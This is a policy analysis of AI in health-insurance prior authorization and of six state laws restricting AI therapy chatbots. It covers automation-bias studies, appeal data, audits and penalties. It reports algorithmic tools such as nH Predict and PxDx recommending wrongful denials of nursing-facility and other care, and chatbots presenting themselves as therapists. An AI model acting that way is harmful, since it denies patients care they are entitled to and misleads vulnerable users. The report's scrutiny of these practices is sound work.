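Insurers want a single federal standard. An executive at the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from helping patients get care. AHIP has called for a "consistent, national approach". The complaint has some basis, since an insurer operating in Iowa, Washington and Georgia has to follow three different rules on who must take part in a refusal, and it is not obvious that patients benefit from the differences. The administration also says state regulation could slow American companies competing with foreign rivals, but this is a weak objection to having a doctor read a file before an insurer refuses care.

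The better argument for a national rule is that only Congress can clearly give the second Spokane neighbor the same protection as the first. State officials don't necessarily object to federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

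Many states fear that Congress will remove their rules and put nothing in their place. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told KFF Health News that the real question was "should it be state or not at all?" ERISA supports his concern. It removed self-funded plans from state insurance regulation in 1974, and federal officials still have not explained what a "full and fair review" requires when a plan uses AI.

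Congress could instead set a minimum standard for every plan and let states go further, as the Affordable Care Act did for appeals in private coverage. A clinician would then have to review the second neighbor's case before her plan could refuse to cover the nursing facility. Insurers want uniform rules, but they would still face different ones in different states.

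## Whether a licensed reviewer changes what the algorithm recommends

A clinician's review protects a patient only if the clinician sometimes disagrees with the software and is right. For the patient with the broken hip, the reviewer needs the part of her record that shows why she can't go home, the time to read it, and enough knowledge of rehabilitation to see the software's mistake. The reviewer also needs some reason to make the effort and the freedom to approve the stay without trouble from a manager, but a license helps mainly with knowledge.

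The patient's record is a limited safeguard. Insurers usually can't open a hospital's files and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Tools that assess when someone can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on who will help at home. If nobody wrote down that the hip patient lives alone up a flight of stairs, the reviewer won't know it either and will probably repeat the software's error.

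A phone call to the patient's doctor could fill that gap. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on health care paperwork, simulates an insurer's review process in which the insurer's physician may make such a call. But the physician sees only the requests that a nurse could not approve, and so knows that a colleague has already doubted each one.

### A simple model of review

The effect of review depends on how many wrong recommendations reach the reviewer as well as on how many the reviewer catches:

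wrongful denials = requests × share flagged for denial × share of flags that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the reviewer turns into approvals. In an example with invented numbers, an insurer receives 10,000 requests, its software flags 15% of them for denial, and 20% of the flags are wrong. Of the patients it wrongly refuses, 10% appeal, and 80% of those win.

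| | Catch rate of 10% | Catch rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged for denial | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong flags | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongful denials after review | 270 | 120 |
| Reversals on appeal | 22 | 10 |
| Wrongful denials that remain | 248 | 110 |

The better reviewer prevents 150 wrongful denials. With the weaker reviewer, about 69% of the wrongly denied patients would have to appeal for appeals to overturn the same number.

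Better software can reduce wrongful denials more than better review does. If only 5% of the flags were wrong, the weaker reviewer would leave 68 wrongful denials, fewer than the careful reviewer leaves with the worse tool. A law that requires only human review does not address how accurate the flags are.

Insurers may also flag more requests when each review costs little, as Cigna did with its PxDx system. If the insurer in the example doubled its flags to 30% of requests and the same share of flags was wrong, even the careful reviewer would leave 240 wrongful denials in place.

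Regulators could not work out what share of the wrong flags reviewers catch just by counting how often reviewers overrule the software. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 300 wrong flags and makes no other changes overrules the software on 180 of the 1,500 files. A reviewer who approves 12% of the files at random also overrules it 180 times, but catches only about 36 of the wrong flags.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

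In studies of diagnosis, researchers have measured something close to how often reviewers catch errors, by giving clinicians wrong advice and seeing who follows it. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is called automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases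 that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice, which is less worrying than following bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer each question alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Comparing the two answers separates the physicians' own judgment from the AI's influence. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers.

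When the system was wrong, physicians did worse with it than on their own. The published counts imply that it gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had answered 48 of those correctly on their own, but only 31 of their final answers were right, so they caught about 34% of the system's errors. Chanda and colleagues do not consider this blind deference, because physicians who started with the right answer kept it 65% of the time when the system was wrong. But they kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

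Those numbers are small but relevant to insurance. Software that recommends a denial can cite the plan's criteria, which makes the recommendation look well founded. The dermatologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the system's, whereas an insurer's reviewer who starts with the recommendation may never form an independent view.

Experience somewhat reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures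 were 82.3% and 45.5%. The results offer some support for rules like Iowa's, which will require a reviewer in a similar specialty, though very experienced readers still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

Showing reviewers how an AI reached its recommendation may not keep them from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

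Nurses often do an insurer's first review, and they made up most of the participants in a small pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. It found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The same article cites a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgment rather than on AI. How much clinicians defer to AI evidently varies with the task and the people doing it.

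*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a randomized trial of pathologists. Adopting the AI's wrong answer led to harm in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. The rate was low mostly because the AI was wrong in just 120 readings. In 10% of those, the pathologist adopted the wrong answer and harm followed.

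No published experiment appears to have tested insurance reviewers in this way. The closest evidence is UnitedHealthcare's early test of a sorting tool, but the Senate subcommittee's account does not establish how many of the extra denials were wrong. Insurers also have not released the most useful basic figure, which is how long people spend on files that end in a denial. *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, from Becker's Payer Issues, quotes researchers who want that figure.

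The clinical experiments may overstate how often insurers' physicians catch an algorithm's errors, because the participants had no employer that saved money when they agreed with the software. The experiments may also understate it, because insurers' physicians handle the same kinds of request every day and learn where a tool goes wrong. The evidence shows that a license doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, but it doesn't measure the rate among insurers' physicians.

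### What appeals reveal about wrongful denials

Critics of insurers often use successful appeals as a substitute measure. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the standard prior authorization denials that patients or doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

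Those rates describe only the people who appealed. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, one insurer's report on a Medicare contract, lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests but only 152 appeals. The insurer granted 147 of them, which is 97% of the appeals but only 6% of the denials. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 6%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong.

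A reversal doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, since the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. The appeal system also affects the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the marketplace. KFF notes that HHS OIG has suggested this makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at the first appeal, in which case a high reversal rate would partly be a sign that the appeal system works.

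A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler (2026) recounts the case of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. According to the complaint, her insurer stopped paying for a nursing facility after ten days, when she could not eat solid food or walk without help. It rejected her appeal a day after she filed it. She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. Her fall doesn't prove that Medicare's rules entitled her to a longer stay, but the rejection of her appeal within a day is only weak evidence that the rules didn't.

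The 2024 figures for nursing facility admissions are harder to dismiss because insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials, which was about 17% of all their denials. HHS OIG found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. UnitedHealth, naviHealth's parent, reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization more than a year earlier and, if that is true, naviHealth issued these denials without it.

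Reversal rates also differ widely between services, which a single average for an insurer would not show. The same group of insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) avoids the selection problem by using a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and physicians examined the medical records for some of them. The estimate that 13% of denials met Medicare's coverage rules comes from this review.

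Whether human review can fix those errors depends on their cause. Some insurers said a request lacked documents when the file already contained enough to justify the care. Careful reading should catch that. Others applied criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as demanding an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A physician who read every page and applied the insurer's criteria would still have refused those requests.

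### The recommendations in Health Affairs

Mello and colleagues made the most developed case for stronger review in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (Health Affairs, January 2026). They support using AI to approve clearly allowable requests, help doctors submit complete ones and draft appeals. They worry about what they call a "toothless human-in-the-loop", a reviewer who is present but has little effect.

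Insurers may press reviewers to follow the software, and staff working under time pressure may not recognize its errors. A tool trained on an insurer's past denials treats them all as correct, including the wrong ones. Supervision is also limited. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, too many to oversee properly.

One proposal would require insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess every harder request without seeing an AI-written summary or a recommended denial. This goes well beyond SB 1120 and most of the later laws, which let the software advise the person who decides.

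The experiments support hiding the software's recommendation from reviewers. The physicians in Chanda's study formed their own opinions first and still abandoned correct answers after seeing the software's, so delaying the recommendation might not be enough. The case against summaries is less certain, because a good summary could help a hurried reviewer find the one note about the stairs, and nobody has compared insurance reviewers with and without summaries. Mello and colleagues accept that insurers would save less time if reviews were thorough. Regulators would also need to check attestations, for which they would want logs of what each reviewer saw.

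They also recommend that insurers test the tools before use, watch for bias and invented facts, train the staff who use them, and update the tools when coverage policies change. Regulators would require insurers to disclose which tools they used and what the results were. Unlike a reviewer's signature, these measures could reduce the number of wrong flags.

### Green's argument that oversight can protect bad tools

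Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, is more skeptical of human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimize flawed tools. Officials and vendors can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

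Green wrote about governments, but the argument also fits insurers. UnitedHealth defends nH Predict by saying that only medical directors can refuse care. A statute requiring that could strengthen this defense even if the directors rarely disagreed with the algorithm's forecast. It could also make insurers comfortable flagging more requests.

Green's objection is strongest against a law that requires only a reviewer's signature. It is less persuasive as a reason to have no review requirement, because insurers used these tools before states passed the laws, and without a requirement they could drop the reviewer and keep the tool. A named physician is also someone the patient's doctor can call and a licensing board can investigate.

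Green would require an organization that wants to use an algorithm to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both before adoption. An insurer could gather some of that evidence cheaply by slipping files with recommendations known to be wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch, as long as a second team corrected any misses before a patient received a letter.

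### Whether the clinician is the weaker judge

An opposite worry is that AI may now be better than the doctors who check it. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Park (2026), a reporter for the South Korean outlet iNews24, reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the system as a step toward AI that surpasses doctors.

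The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the doctors, who were generalists. In a hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. But researchers from Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital also reported in April that an AI model diagnosed patients better than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). *AI Consilium* summarizes two randomized trials in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone.

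Coverage review is a different task from diagnosing the study's simulated cases. Each case had a known diagnosis, so the researchers could check the system's answer. Medical necessity decisions have no equivalent reference answer, and Ziegler points out that neither Congress nor the federal health department has issued a binding definition of the term for Medicare. MAI-DxO could also request whatever information it needed next, while an insurer's software often works from what the hospital sent. Microsoft built its system to find the right diagnosis, but an insurer may tune its software to match its own criteria or past denials, so a more capable model could reproduce a bad policy more consistently. The study did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes.

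Most human-review laws also limit the harm a weak reviewer can do. If the software may approve requests alone but a person must confirm its denials, the reviewer can only uphold a denial or change it to an approval, and a mistaken approval is usually less harmful than a mistaken denial. The protection is weaker when the software sends unapproved requests to the reviewer without a recommendation, because the reviewer may then deny care that a better system would have allowed.

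The Microsoft result therefore better supports using AI to find care that patients need. For example, AI could check physicians' proposed denials and send doubtful ones to a second physician. The result gives little support for letting software refuse care on its own.

### Audits, workload limits and penalties

Ziegler argues that federal regulators rely too much on procedure at the start of a case and should look at outcomes. She wants insurers to disclose more about their denials, and patients to get more specific denial letters and more help with appeals. Those reforms would make appeals more useful, but patients too ill or discouraged to appeal would still go uncounted.

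Outcome audits would count wrongful refusals. A regulator could draw refusals at random, as HHS OIG did, and have independent physicians decide them again. A simple random sample of 250 refusals would measure a 13% error rate to within about four percentage points. The regulator would need a sample that size for each insurer, and larger samples to compare the tools an insurer uses. The physicians should not see the original decision, because they may defer to it as other clinicians defer to software.

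Better routine data would not replace an audit, but it would help auditors decide where to look, for example by showing which contractors have unusual figures. HHS OIG has urged CMS to collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor involved. CMS (2026) has proposed that insurers report how many urgent requests they approve after appeal and how many they still refuse.

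Workload limits directly address how much time reviewers have for each file, but none of the state insurance laws sets one. In the invented example, spending two minutes on each of the 1,500 flagged files would take 50 hours, and spending 15 minutes would take 375. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 10% to 60%, each additional wrongful denial prevented would require a little over two more hours of a physician's time. Those hours would probably cost much less than a $16,000 nursing facility stay. But the higher catch rate is an assumption, and a physician can leave a file open for 15 minutes without reading it. A cap on daily cases, with more time for complicated ones, would probably work better than requiring the same minimum time for every file.

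Penalties for overturned denials would give the insurer a reason to care about the reviewer's accuracy. They would have to be large, because few wrongful denials are overturned. Suppose an insurer saves $16,000 each time it wrongly denies a stay, and 17% of those denials are overturned, as in the nursing facility figures. The penalty would have to be about $78,000 per overturned denial, on top of the cost of the care, before wrongful denials stopped being profitable.

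A penalty that large could backfire. An insurer might fight appeals that it now concedes, and it would be penalized for some denials that were reasonable until the doctor sent a missing document. Basing the penalty on a random audit would avoid the first problem, since discouraging appeals would not lower the error rate. Auditors could avoid penalizing reasonable denials by judging each one on the file as it stood at the time. Patients in the sample would still get their answer late, so the law should also require the insurer to reopen any case the auditors find it decided wrongly.

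## State laws that bar AI from delivering therapy

Most of the insurance laws let software advise the clinician who makes the decision. The laws on AI therapy are stricter and mostly keep software out of the conversation with the patient. A practical reason for the difference is that a physician can correct a bad recommendation before the insurer sends its letter, but a therapist can't check a chatbot's messages before the client reads them.

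Nevada passed the first of these bans in June 2025, and Illinois followed in August. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee and Colorado may not belong on that list, because Tennessee's law restricts what an AI system may claim to be, and Colorado's contains no general ban on offering AI therapy. The other five states prohibit companies from offering therapy without a human professional, but they define therapy and professionals differently.

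### Illinois's act

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, Public Act 104-0054, took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025. Under section 20, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The rule expressly includes internet-based AI and applies equally to unlicensed people who offer therapy in person. Bob Morgan, who sponsored the bill, objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability", according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the announcement from the state's licensing department (IDFPR), also mentions protecting therapists' jobs.

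The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Read alone, "improve" would cover a meditation class. Section 35 exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A chatbot can't use the peer support exemption, because the act defines peer support as the work of "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction. Religious counseling likewise has to come from clergy or other religious leaders. That leaves software companies with the self-help exemption, and it is not obvious that a conversational program is a "material" or a "resource".

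Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analyzing anonymized data to track progress. The therapist takes full responsibility for everything the system produces. Parts of the law are carelessly drafted. It bars administrative support from involving "communication" but lists drafting communications as an example, and anonymized data would be little use for tracking one client's progress.

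Even under a therapist's supervision, AI may not:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication"
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, if this happens in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental health concern. A clinic arguably breaks the rule if its scheduling bot consoles a distressed client.

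Only the rule on treatment plans resembles the human-review requirements in insurance. The act sets no standard for the therapist's review, so a therapist could approve a plan after a glance, much as an insurer's physician could sign a denial after 20 seconds. But the therapist is better able to catch a mistake, because they have met the client.

The ban on using AI to detect emotions applies even if a therapist reviews the output. A therapist may let AI draft a six-month treatment plan, subject to review, but may not let it note that the client sounded anxious, though it is hard to see why the note is more dangerous than the plan.

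The consent rule applies when AI assists with supplementary tasks and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent. The client can withdraw consent later. A therapist who dictates notes to an AI tool after an unrecorded session does not need consent under this act.

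After a hearing, the licensing department may impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The department has promised a fine for every confirmed violation (IDFPR, 2025), but the act does not define what counts as one violation. For an app with 5,000 users in Illinois, the maximum would be $10,000 if the whole product counts as one violation and $50 million if each user counts as a separate one.

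### Physicians and the Illinois definition

Read literally, the act's definition of "licensed professional" excludes psychiatrists, many of whom provide psychotherapy. The definition lists psychologists, social workers, counselors and several others, and ends with any other professional whom the state authorizes to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Because psychiatrists are physicians, section 20 would forbid them to offer therapy in Illinois, with or without AI, since no licensed professional would be conducting it. A court would very probably reject that reading. The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, and nothing in it suggests that legislators wanted to stop psychiatrists from providing therapy.

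Lawmakers more likely meant to exempt physicians from the restrictions on using AI. The consent rule and the four prohibitions bind only licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist could use emotion-detecting software that a psychologist could not. It is less clear whether a psychiatrist could let a chatbot talk to patients. The general ban on offering therapy would still apply, and the psychiatrist would have to argue that a physician is qualified to conduct therapy under one part of section 20 but is not a licensed professional under the next part.

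### Nevada's "specifically programmed" test

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, regulates the software more directly. It prohibits companies from offering Nevadans an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide a service or experience that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Such care includes the practice of psychology, counseling, social work, psychiatry and related professions.

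This test has the advantage of relying on Nevada's existing definitions of those professions, but it is harder to apply to language models, which learn most of their behavior from training data rather than from rules written for each task. A company that instructs a general model to act as a therapist has probably programmed it specifically for that purpose. A company that trains its general chatbot to respond kindly to people in distress could say it was only making an all-purpose product safer.

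AB 406 also bars companies from stating or implying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, that users can obtain such care by talking to it, or that the system or its avatar is a therapist, counselor or doctor. Companies may not "knowingly cause or program" a chatbot to make these claims either. The word "knowingly" matters because a chatbot may call itself a therapist when a user asks it to play one.

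Nevada's self-help exemption covers advertisements and other statements about self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care, but it does not mention offering the products themselves. Read literally, it would let a company advertise an app that the company could not lawfully provide. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, and the state must sue to collect it, whereas Illinois's department can impose a fine after its own hearing.

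Nevada restricts clinicians, including psychiatrists, more than Illinois does. They may not use AI "in connection with" providing care directly to a patient, except for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes. The law makes no exception for AI-drafted treatment plans, even if the clinician approves them. Clinicians must independently check the accuracy of anything AI generates for billing or session notes, and their licensing boards can discipline them for violations. Unlike Illinois's law, Nevada's does not require the client's consent.

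AB 406 bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. School staff may still use it for administrative tasks or as allowed by a policy that the state education department must write. The policy must include a way for the department to examine the tools' accuracy and effectiveness, which no other part of the law requires. Because the policy can override the limits on clinicians, a school psychologist could have more freedom to use AI than a psychologist in private practice.

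### The laws of 2026

Maine and Rhode Island copied Illinois's basic ban, while Vermont and Colorado departed from it further.

| Law | In force | Who may not offer AI therapy | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | AI companies | Up to $15,000 per violation; professional discipline |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | August 2025 | Anyone, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 per violation |
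| Vermont Act 156 | June 2026 | Corporations and other entities, unless a mental health professional provides it | Consumer protection suits, including private ones; professional discipline |
| Rhode Island S 2197 | June 2026 | Anyone, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Stated penalties only for breaches of confidentiality |
| Maine LD 2082 | July 2026 | Anyone, unless a licensed professional provides it | Unfair trade practices law; professional discipline |
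| Colorado HB 26-1195 | August 2026 | No general ban | Professional discipline; consumer protection law |

Maine's law is the closest to Illinois's. It also preserves clients' right to sue over harm from a therapist's use of AI, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026). Licensing boards must write detailed rules, which need the legislature's approval. *Maine*, from the law firm Orrick's tracker, lists the first three of Illinois's limits on therapists but no ban on detecting emotions. Maine also seems to have avoided the confusion about physicians. The Maine Department of Professional and Financial Regulation relayed the medical board's suggestion about where to put the rules for the board's license holders, and the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the suggested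 section number.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) lets a chatbot hold therapeutic conversations with a client who has an established relationship with a licensed professional and has consented. A therapist could have a client practice coping exercises with a chatbot between weekly sessions, which Illinois would forbid. AI may not make independent decisions or determine the treatment plan.

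Rhode Island therapists are responsible for clinical judgment and "reasonable therapeutic oversight", but not for the vendor's design or the chatbot's outputs. Illinois makes therapists responsible for all of these. Rhode Island's approach is fairer to therapists, who can't inspect a vendor's model, but the act does not make anyone else responsible for a dangerous reply. The act also requires therapists to monitor the safety of clients who disclose that they use AI on their own. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) predicts that this duty will be difficult to carry out because the act does not define adequate monitoring.

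Enforcement is the weakest part of Rhode Island's law. The state's health agency may investigate any violation and write regulations, but the act attaches penalties only to breaches of confidentiality, so a company that sells an AI therapist would break the law but face no stated fine. The therapy law has applied since June 22, 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) instead gives January 1, 2027, the effective date of Rhode Island's separate law on companion chatbots.

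Vermont requires a mental health professional to review AI's work, but that professional does not always need a license. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts physicians, peer support providers and unlicensed psychotherapists on the state's roster among mental health professionals. These professionals may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if they review and approve "any mental health services". The act does not specify whether a therapist must approve each of a chatbot's replies or may read the transcript afterward. Legislators seem to have expected to return to the subject, since they asked an advisory council for recommendations by January 15, 2027.

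Vermont's AI therapy law is also the only one of the six that expressly lets private parties sue a company that breaks the ban. That could matter more than the size of a fine, because a small state's attorney general can't watch every app. But the ban applies to "a corporation or entity", so an individual who offers a therapy bot under his own name may not be covered.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) mainly restricts therapists. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only in real time, while the therapist and client both actively participate. A client could rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot while the therapist watches and comments, but the therapist could not assign the same exercise as homework and read the transcript later. Therapists may recommend wellness tools for use between sessions if the tools do not treat mental disorders and clearly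 disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

Colorado's HB 26-1195 bars companies only from claiming that an AI system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that users' data has protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. The Colorado House Democrats said the law makes sure that a licensed professional delivers psychotherapy, which is true of clinics, but the law does not stop a company from offering the same conversations under another name. The state might still be able to act under its older licensing law, and a separate Colorado law will bar insurers from covering AI psychotherapy.

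### Four products under the six laws

These are the likeliest results under the wording of each law:

| State | App sold as an AI therapist | General chatbot asked about panic attacks | Mood journal | Note-taking tool that labels emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful, except perhaps for physicians |
| Nevada | Unlawful | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful |
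| Colorado | Unlawful as marketed | Lawful if it does not claim to be a therapist | Lawful | Lawful with consent and review |
| Maine | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful with consent |
| Rhode Island | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Vermont | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful with review |

A company that sells an app as an AI therapist could probably comply with Colorado's law by relabeling the app and removing the claim from the chatbot's replies. Relabeling would not be enough in Illinois and Maine, because those states ban providing therapy as well as advertising it. In Nevada, the developer's instructions to the model would be better evidence than the slogan of whether the app is self-help. For example, it would be hard to argue that an app is self-help if a hidden prompt instructs the chatbot to conduct a 12-week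 course of treatment for depression.

Some states make exceptions for AI tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Rhode Island exempts cleared tools, and Vermont allows them if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them. Orrick reports that Maine makes an exception for AI that the federal health department has authorized. Illinois and Nevada make no such exception, so a product that passed federal review could still be unlawful there. Colorado exempts products that the FDA has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, but only if they do not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Companies would often seek authorization for those uses, so the exemption covers little.

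Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that her heart is racing and she thinks she is dying. The chatbot explains what a panic attack is, suggests slow breathing and tells her when to seek emergency care. This exchange falls most clearly outside Nevada's law, because nobody specifically programmed the chatbot to be a therapist. The article *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* interprets both states' 2025 laws as banning therapy by general-purpose models, but that is hard to reconcile with Nevada's wording.

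Illinois is a closer case because the advice is meant to improve her mental health, but the company does not purport to offer therapy, and the reply resembles a page from a self-help book. Rhode Island's definition is safer for the company because it leaves out the word "improve". Vermont's definition covers services delivered through therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions, which are final determinations about diagnosis or treatment. A single explanation of panic attacks probably does not include such a decision.

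The answer becomes less certain if she returns every night for three months and the chatbot sets her exercises and adjusts them as she improves. A person who offered that service to the public would probably need a license. Illinois's act does not make clear whether the product's purpose or the conversation's content decides the case. In Maine, the sponsor's office said the bill would keep chatbots "such as ChatGPT" from replacing therapists, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. That statement suggests concern about general chatbots, but a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means.

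**A mood journal app** that stores daily entries and charts them should be lawful in all six states. Colorado's exemption names both journaling and mood monitoring. The answer is less certain if the app's AI tells a user that she is usually anxious on Sundays and suggests calling a friend, because that is feedback meant to help her mental health. The self-help exemptions in Illinois and Rhode Island probably cover such feedback, while a company in Vermont would have to argue that its app does not provide mental health services. The app carries more legal risk if a therapist in Illinois assigns it, because its replies could then count as therapeutic communication in a professional setting.

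In Illinois, a therapist may use an AI tool to transcribe a session and draft notes if the client has consented. The tool may record that the client said she felt sad, since that only reports her words. If it infers from her voice that she was angry, it is detecting an emotion, which is unlawful even if the therapist reviews the notes. This rule could be hard to follow, because a language model asked for an ordinary summary may write that the client "appeared anxious".

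Nevada lets AI help with session notes, but a tool that labels emotions looks more like clinical assessment than administration. Colorado permits such a tool if the client consents in writing, and a therapist may not turn away a client who refuses. Rhode Island's consent rule, read literally, covers recorded sessions only when the AI is a companion or simulates emotional attachment, so it may not apply to an ordinary note-taking tool. Nixon Peabody points to another Rhode Island law from 2026 that fills part of this gap by requiring providers to notify patients when AI documents a visit and to check the documentation for accuracy.

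### How companies and regulators have responded

Regulators do not appear to have publicized any fine or order under these laws, but they may have resolved complaints privately. The clearest effects so far have come from companies' own decisions. Ash, which marketed itself as "the first AI designed for therapy", blocked users in Illinois after the state passed its law, according to AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*.

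Earkick kept its chatbot available in Illinois. The company found much of the state's law "very muddy", Fortune (2025) reported. Earkick at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, but later adopted the word because users used it in their reviews and it helped the app appear in searches. In the autumn of 2025, the company dropped therapy and medical terms. Its website had previously promised an "empathetic AI counselor", according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025).

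Changing those words strengthens Earkick's claim to the self-help exemption, which depends partly on what a product purports to offer, but the conversations themselves may not have changed. To prove that Earkick still provides therapy, Illinois would probably need transcripts and an expert's opinion on whether the conversations amount to treatment.

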